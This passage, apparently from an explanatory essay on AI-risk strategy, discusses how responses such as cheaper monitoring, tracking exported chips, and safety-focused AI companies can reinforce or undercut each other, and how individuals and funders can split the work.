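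The case for combining responses is stronger if one makes another easier. Cheaper monitoring would help a company detect dangerous behaviour and make a common rule less expensive to follow, so work on it is useful whether or not governments act. Similarly, tracking exported chips supports existing export controls and would help inspectors find chips under an agreement. Amodei supports a bill that would require closer tracking, and at the end of November lawmakers were trying to include it in a defence bill.

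People working on the problem can pursue a mixed strategy as a group without each person dividing their time. An engineer who can improve monitoring equipment, for example, may achieve little by lobbying. A small donor can also give everything to whichever project would use the next dollar best, since a small donation will hardly change the returns. A large foundation has to consider whether its own spending will use up the best opportunities.

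Some responses also work against each other. The playbook includes careful but successful AI projects, but it acknowledges that many people concerned about extinction think such projects do more harm than good. As in the dispute over Anthropic's "race to the top", such a company might raise standards but also push its rivals to move faster. It would also need to keep its customers and investors while campaigning for limits on its own products. Including one in a mixed strategy helps only if the safeguards and political support it contributes outweigh the harm from the extra speed.
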